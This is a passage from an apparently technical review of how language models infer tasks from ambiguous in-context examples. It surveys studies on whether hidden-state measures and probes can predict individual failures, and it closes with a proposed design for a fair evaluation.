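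The last row is hard to explain if the models are simple Bayesian learners. If each informative example had shifted the odds as much as the restaurant review above, eight of them would have multiplied the odds by about 43 million. The examples must have shifted the models' odds much less than that, or the models must have started with very low odds on the alternative task.

A third possibility is that the models inferred the alternative task but could not do it. Every answer matches one feature or the other, so a model that guesses at random scores 50% on each. Text-davinci-002's rise from 30.5% to 51.6% could mean that it often stopped using the standard label without finding the right replacement.

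Results for individual features support this possibility. In the task about whether one sentence follows from another, using label words for genres, such as government and fiction, raised text-davinci-002's use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%. But an instruction to judge by word overlap between the sentences lowered its use of overlap from 39.2% to 35.4%. The instruction left the model little to infer, so it probably had trouble applying the rule.

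### Newer models

Later models also favour one feature over another when the demonstrations fit both. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, showed three models a green cube named "dax" and a yellow sphere named "fep", then asked about a yellow cube. The models generally chose by shape rather than colour, and this preference was stronger with pictures than with written descriptions. In descriptions, they also leaned towards whichever feature came first, so the category they inferred changed with the word order, even though "color red and shape cube" describes the same object as "shape cube and color red".

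A model can infer an unintended task and still give the right answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a simple rule. The models had to state the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. The models received each colour as a number, and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occurred least often and returning the second smallest. That rule fitted every demonstration and happened to give the correct output for the new grid.

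With grids written as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% that people solved. But about 27% of its correct outputs came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people. The comparison with people is uneven because they saw pictures, so they could not have relied on the numbers. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

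When given pictures, the models more often inferred the right task but carried it out badly. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

These results depend on the assumption that a stated rule reflects how the model found its answer. Beger and colleagues checked this and found that the output matched the rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. But in *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) found a large mismatch in a different setting. They gave four models (24 to 72 billion parameters) 100 or 200 examples that fitted only one rule of the permitted kind. Each input had seven or eight attributes, and the rule used at most four of them.

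The models predicted 67–83% of new labels correctly, while the rules they stated would have predicted only 50–63%, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, the models listed about seven attributes as relevant. A model can therefore state the wrong rule even when the demonstrations are unambiguous, and its stated rule may be a poor guide to its predictions. The two studies' results may differ because Beger's models wrote the rule and the output in the same response, while Liu and colleagues asked for them separately.

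### Details that a speaker leaves out

Instructions can be ambiguous too. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026), three models from 2025 followed instructions from two simulated speakers to build structures from coloured blocks. Some instructions omitted a colour or a number. For example, "stack three green blocks" was followed by "build a yellow stack" beside them, where the natural assumption is that the yellow stack also has three blocks.

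One speaker, Pia, left out a detail only when this assumption was correct. For the other speaker, Lisa, it was correct in only 4 of 12 incomplete instructions. The models saw the intended structure after each attempt, so they could learn how far to trust each speaker.

In a second version, the models could ask one question per structure. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. If asking guarantees a correct structure, it yields 5 points. A guess that is right with probability p yields 20p − 10 points on average, so asking is better only when p is below 0.75. The best policy was therefore never to ask Pia questions and, after some experience, to ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction.

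| Model | Made the natural assumption (Pia) | Made the natural assumption (Lisa) | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Overall accuracy with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

The question counts are averages over 20 instructions from each speaker, 12 of them incomplete. All three models were good at filling in missing details, but none adjusted its questions well to the speaker. When Lisa gave incomplete instructions in the version without questions, GPT-5.1 lowered its confidence more than the other models did, by 0.6 points on a four-point scale. Yet it never asked her anything in the version that allowed questions. It could evidently detect that she was unreliable but did not use this information to decide when to ask.

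### Well-separated clouds and the wrong task

Suppose a researcher records hidden states from prompts that clearly demonstrate sentiment and others that clearly demonstrate topic, and the two task clouds don't overlap. The model then receives the ambiguous film and restaurant reviews in a prompt whose author meant topic. If the model is strongly biased toward sentiment, the new hidden state could land deep inside the sentiment cloud, with sentiment prompts as its ten nearest neighbours. The clouds are still perfectly separated, but the model will probably get every positive restaurant review wrong. Unlike the XOR prompts that overlapped with the Null task, this prompt has a clear representation of the wrong task.

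As with the food and travel sentences earlier, cleanly separated label manifolds wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

Adding ambiguous prompts to the clouds would not solve the problem, because an author who means sentiment and one who means topic could write the same prompt. The model would then have the same hidden state for both, and no measurement of that state could reveal which task the author intended. If the two kinds of author were equally common, the ambiguity of the prompts would limit a decoder to identifying the intended task half the time, even if the model handled clear prompts perfectly.

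### Locating a prompt among candidate tasks

A researcher can still estimate which task the model has inferred by comparing the prompt's hidden state with the centre of each candidate task's cluster of hidden states. The centres are calculated from prompts whose examples fit only one task. If the closest centre belongs to a task the prompt's author did not intend, the model is likely to fail on inputs where the two tasks require different answers.

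Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) provide some support for this approach in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences from three hidden tasks, such as rolls of three differently biased dice. After accounting for the current token, they found that each hidden state in most layers was close to a weighted average of the three tasks' vectors, with weights that closely followed the probabilities Bayes' rule assigns to the tasks. When they changed the weights, the model's predictions moved towards the matching mixture, so the position of the hidden state affected the output.

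If a language model worked the same way, its hidden state for the ambiguous reviews would lie 20% of the way from the sentiment centre to the topic centre. The informative restaurant review would move it to about 69%.

The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. But they had no exact probabilities to compare with these weights, and they did not change the hidden states to test whether the output would change accordingly.

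Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave Llama-3 8B prompts that mixed examples of different tasks, such as translating numbers into French and into German. The task vector for a two-task mixture lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. However, each example clearly demonstrated one task. A prompt whose examples all fit both tasks might produce a different geometry, especially if the model is much more likely to perform one of the tasks.

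The most closely related study of a model's internal activity on ambiguous examples is *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025). Some English verbs, such as "put", have the same form in the present and past tense, so "put → put" fits both a past-tense task and a copying task. When seven of the ten examples used such verbs, Gemma-2 2B still gave the right past tense 95% of the time.

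The researchers then blocked the flow of information between examples, so that each could affect the answer only on its own. Accuracy on the ambiguous prompts fell to 56%, and the model usually copied the query when it was wrong. On ordinary past-tense prompts, the same restriction left accuracy at 93%. Restoring many of the connections between examples brought accuracy on the ambiguous prompts back to 89.9%.

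Bakalova and colleagues tested which examples mattered by replacing the activity that the final arrow's position received from some of them. Replacing it for the seven ambiguous verbs made little difference, but replacing it for the other three greatly reduced accuracy, even when the new activity came from a prompt with only clear past-tense examples. The original activity at those three examples must have reflected the presence of the ambiguous verbs, which helped the model resist copying.

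This experiment traced how information flowed and did not measure separability or dimension. Three of the examples also made clear which task the author meant. No published study appears to have measured either quantity on prompts whose examples all fit two tasks.

Comparing a prompt with candidate tasks also depends on the list including the task the model inferred. If the list contains only sentiment and topic but the model has inferred "is the review long?", a weighted average will still divide its weight between the two listed tasks. A poor fit could indicate that a task is missing. In most of the 12 pretrained models that Yan and colleagues studied, strange variants of familiar tasks produced hidden states almost entirely outside the space of the listed task vectors. A more ordinary unlisted task might fit well enough that no one would notice it was missing.

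Few researchers would have thought to list "the second smallest of the rarest numbers" as a candidate for the middle-colour puzzle. They could ask the model to suggest candidates, but the models Liu and colleagues tested often could not describe the rule behind a set of examples, even when they predicted fairly well from them.

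## Predicting single failures from hidden states

A measure may separate hard tasks from easy ones without predicting which attempt at a given task will fail. Han and colleagues found a link between decodability and accuracy across 12 tasks, but it concerns only the difficulty of whole tasks. When Kirsanov and colleagues compared good and bad draws of five demonstrations for the same task, capacity hardly differed.

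The usual score for such predictions is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The predictor assigns each attempt a risk of failure, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure received a higher risk than a randomly chosen success, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 prompts for task A and on 20 of 100 for task B. A predictor gives every task A prompt a risk of 0.1 and every task B prompt a risk of 0.8. Pairing each of the 90 failures with each of the 110 successes gives 9,900 pairs:

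| Failure from | Success from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 80 × 90 = 7,200 | Correct | 7,200 |
| A | B | 10 × 20 = 200 | Wrong | 0 |
| A | A | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| B | B | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tie | 800 |

The pooled AUROC is 8,450/9,900, or about 0.85. Within either task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The predictor has identified the harder task and nothing else. In general,

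pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (between-task AUROC)

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. Here w is about 0.25, but it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. At a w of 0.0007, which is typical of a dataset with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, even perfect prediction within tasks would raise the pooled score by less than 0.001. With one attempt per task, w is zero.

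Two studies from October 2026 tested how well probes trained on hidden states can predict or locate failures. Neither used demonstrations, but both included the kind of controls that a test with demonstrations would need.

### Ten attempts at the same coding task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, language models that work through a task over many turns by running commands and reading the results. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had each attempted 500 software-engineering tasks ten times.

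The researchers cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and took the hidden state at the last token the model had written, from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. They trained a linear probe for each combination of turn and layer to predict whether the run would fail. They kept all attempts at a task together in cross-validation, so they tested each probe only on tasks it had not been trained on. The within-task score uses only tasks with both successes and failures, of which there were 142 for Laguna and 174 for Qwen.

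The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, only one combination, for Qwen, was significantly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.551. The Laguna data were extensive enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weaker signal.

A baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best Laguna probe at every cut-off, by 0.03 to 0.09. The baseline's within-task AUROC was 0.502–0.503. On a larger set of 80,036 runs, the researchers scored each run by how often the same model's other attempts at the task had failed. These scores had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 without using any information from the run itself. Published failure predictors often report pooled AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94.

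Single failures become somewhat easier to predict later in a run. A predictor using features of the agents' behaviour, such as error messages and repetition, had a within-task AUROC of 0.509 after one turn and 0.598 after ten in the same set of runs. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker models. Across 17 models, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.66, and the AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest.

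Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also estimated how good a predictor must be to be useful. In simulations that replayed recorded Laguna runs, stopping likely failures early increased the number of tasks solved only when the predictor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Knowing which tasks were hard was more useful, because the agent could use its budget on the easier ones.

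### Locating the step where reasoning fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters. For each wrong attempt, they restarted the model from several points in its reasoning and counted how often it went on to reach the right answer. This let them sort the failures into three kinds:

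| Failure | Success when restarted | Share missed by the 8B probe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | At most 10%, even from the beginning | 80% |
| Lost partway | Above 10% at first, but not after a certain step | 81% |
| Near miss | Above 10% even from the last point checked | 47% |

The probe was a small transformer that read hidden states from layers 23 and 24 and predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. A failure counted as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being correct.

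At the end of the reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A baseline that used only features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The probe's advantage was statistically reliable but below 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that the probe used information specific to the hidden states.

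Removing the effects of reasoning length, problem difficulty and three other variables lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.73 and 0.72. These are not within-problem scores. Difficulty was measured by the dataset's own rating, not by how often Qwen3 solved each problem, so some of the probe's remaining predictive power could still reflect difficulty.

Another probe was trained on the same hidden states, with the success rates from the restarts as its target. The original 8B probe usually rated attempts lost partway as more likely to be correct than near misses (AUROC 0.76), while the new one tended to do the reverse (0.40). The failures a probe catches therefore depend on how it is trained as well as on the information in the hidden states.

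Finding the step where an attempt was lost proved harder. On 2,289 such attempts by the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time. A rule that always guessed the same fraction of the way through an attempt did so 46.9% of the time, and the probe did not beat it in any of ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a gain of 2.6 percentage points under one training setting but no reliable gain under the other.

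Subhnil and colleagues also tried a geometric score that needed no training. It measures the distance between a step's hidden state and the hidden states from correct solutions to the same problem. At layers 23 and 24, its AUROC for picking out the critical step was 0.55–0.56, compared with 0.63–0.74 for the step's position in the reasoning. The score also requires at least one correct solution, so it cannot be used on problems the model never solves.

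Measurement problems may partly explain these negative results. In about half the attempts, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. The researchers also located each critical step using only 4 to 16 restarts per point, so some labels were probably wrong.

### The same probe across problems and within them

Bulut (2026) makes the most direct comparison in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, using 128 mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had attempted 256 times each. A probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted success with a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to a published result. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.496.

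A probe trained on many problems may learn to detect difficulty, because difficulty explains most of the failures. To prevent this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training. The within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens and peaked at 0.556 after 32. When Bulut trained a separate probe for each problem, three problems had a strong signal from the start. In two of them, the failed attempts were several times shorter than the successful ones, which suggests the model had skipped the reasoning.

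This result doesn't carry over directly to demonstrations. Repeated attempts at one mathematics problem start from the same prompt and differ only in the tokens the model samples, so there may be little to tell them apart after four tokens. Two different sets of demonstrations, however, produce different hidden states before the model writes anything.

*Easier to Judge than to Find* provides the closest evidence here, as it tested each query with 1,000 random draws of demonstrations. On a question-classification dataset, Llama-3-8B answered 64% of the queries correctly with almost any draw, 22% with about half of the draws, and 7% with almost none. The paper's difficulty groups imply that a score based only on a query's group would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.90. Therefore, the paper's hidden-state probe could have separated successes from failures largely by detecting hard queries.

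There is better evidence that some draws are predictably good. The study's selection method drew demonstrations at random until a classifier accepted a set. This raised average accuracy across five datasets to 77.6%, from 73.3% with a single random draw. A classifier that recognised only the query's difficulty could not have produced this gain, because it would have rated every draw for a given query the same. But the classifiers read the prompt's text for all except the hardest group of queries the method tried to rescue, so most of the gain probably did not come from Llama's hidden states.

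### What one prompt can supply

A single prompt gives one hidden state at each layer and token, so it has no manifold capacity. Researchers can calculate capacity for one set of demonstrations by pairing it with many labelled queries, as Kirsanov and colleagues did, but they could use the same queries to measure accuracy directly. Other measures do have a value for each prompt:

| Measure | What researchers need beforehand | Value for one prompt |
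|---|---|---|
| Manifold capacity | Many prompts sorted by correct answer | No |
| Distance to the centre of a task cloud | Clear prompts for each candidate task | Yes |
| Trained probe | Past prompts marked as successes or failures | Yes |
| Movement of the hidden state between tokens | Nothing | Yes |
| Output confidence | Nothing | Yes |

Probes need the most data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used 5 to 50 generated answers per question to label the training data, then trained probes on hidden states from before the model began to answer. For a small mathematics model, the probes' AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on word frequencies and 0.61 for one based on question length. For the larger GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model's reasoning effort rose from low to high. The probes' input depends only on the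 question, so their prediction is the same for every attempt at it.

Measuring how far the hidden state moves requires no labels, but the movement tends to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions only late in the process. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state moved between steps as it solved school mathematics problems. The distance from step 1 to step 2 was almost the same for correct and incorrect solutions (170.1 and 169.8). From the last step to the answer, it was 115.0 for correct solutions and 101.6 for incorrect ones. Classifiers using late features reached an AUROC of 0.87, while those using early features averaged about 0.63. The model gave only one answer to each question, so even the late signal may reflect how hard the question was.

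Bulut tested whether early movement of the hidden state improved on a baseline that used only information about the question. Adding 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens, including the size and movement of the hidden state, raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. With only 33 test runs, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so a useful effect remains possible.

Tokens from the same prompt resemble each other, so treating each one as independent evidence can make a weak measure look strong. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026), geometric differences between groups of prompts were often highly significant when the analysis treated each token as a data point. When it treated each prompt as a data point, with 15 prompts in each group, two of the three measures were significant in at most 1 of 20 runs, and the third was significant in 3.

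### Confidence and agreement as baselines

Internal measures sometimes improve on simple baselines, but usually not by much. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared probes with confidence signals from the model's output, using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.25. A linear probe did best, with a score of 0.198. After every signal was rescaled to match observed success rates, the linear probe still had the best Brier score, but the output signals were generally better calibrated.

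Combining a probe's score with features of the written reasoning may work better than using either alone. When Subhnil and colleagues added their probe's score to those features, AUROC rose by 0.034 to 0.041.

Another baseline is to ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), probes can estimate one measure of this agreement from a single pass through the model. Using the hidden states this way saves computation, but they may hold no information that repeated sampling would miss. Agreement would fail on Liu's prompts, where every animal had the same label, because the model would repeat the same wrong answer.

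In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe on hidden states could detect that a model was working from corrupted input, while the confidence the model stated in words did not reflect the problem. However, stated confidence is a weaker baseline than the probabilities in the output matrix, and the paper notes that detecting the corruption is different from predicting what the model will do.

### A fair test for demonstrations

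A fair test would pair many sets of demonstrations for each task with the same queries. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) has a suitable design, with ten fixed sets of demonstrations for each task and prompt length, and balanced labels where possible. Researchers could then compare successes and failures on the same query, so that the predictor could not rely on differences in task or query difficulty. They should use the model's most probable answer, because random sampling would add failures unrelated to the demonstrations.

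Some draws of examples should fit several tasks and others only one. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* used two such pools of examples with the same queries. The queries should include cases where the candidate tasks require different answers. A wrong answer that fits a rival task would suggest that the model inferred that task, while one that fits none of the tasks might mean that the model inferred the right task but carried it out badly.

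Researchers would choose the layer, token and formula using one group of tasks, then test those choices once on held-out tasks. For a distance measure, they could still use clear prompts from the held-out tasks to find the centre of each task's cloud of hidden states. They could not use success or failure on those tasks to adjust the measure or train a probe.

The baselines should include the model's confidence in its answer, agreement between answers, and simple features of the prompt such as its length. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests another baseline, the probability the model gives each demonstration's label as it reads the prompt. If the model is inferring the task, later labels should be easier to predict. Measuring these probabilities takes only one pass and needs no extra labelled data.

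The main result would be the increase in within-query AUROC from adding the geometric measure to these baselines, compared with a minimum increase set in advance. The test would have to be fairly large. With 20 held-out tasks, one query per task and 50 draws per query, half of them successful, the formula in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' study gives a standard deviation of 0.018 for the within-query AUROC of an uninformative predictor. The test would then have about an 80% chance of detecting a within-query AUROC of 0.55. Extra queries per task would add less information than independent ones, because they would share the same draws.
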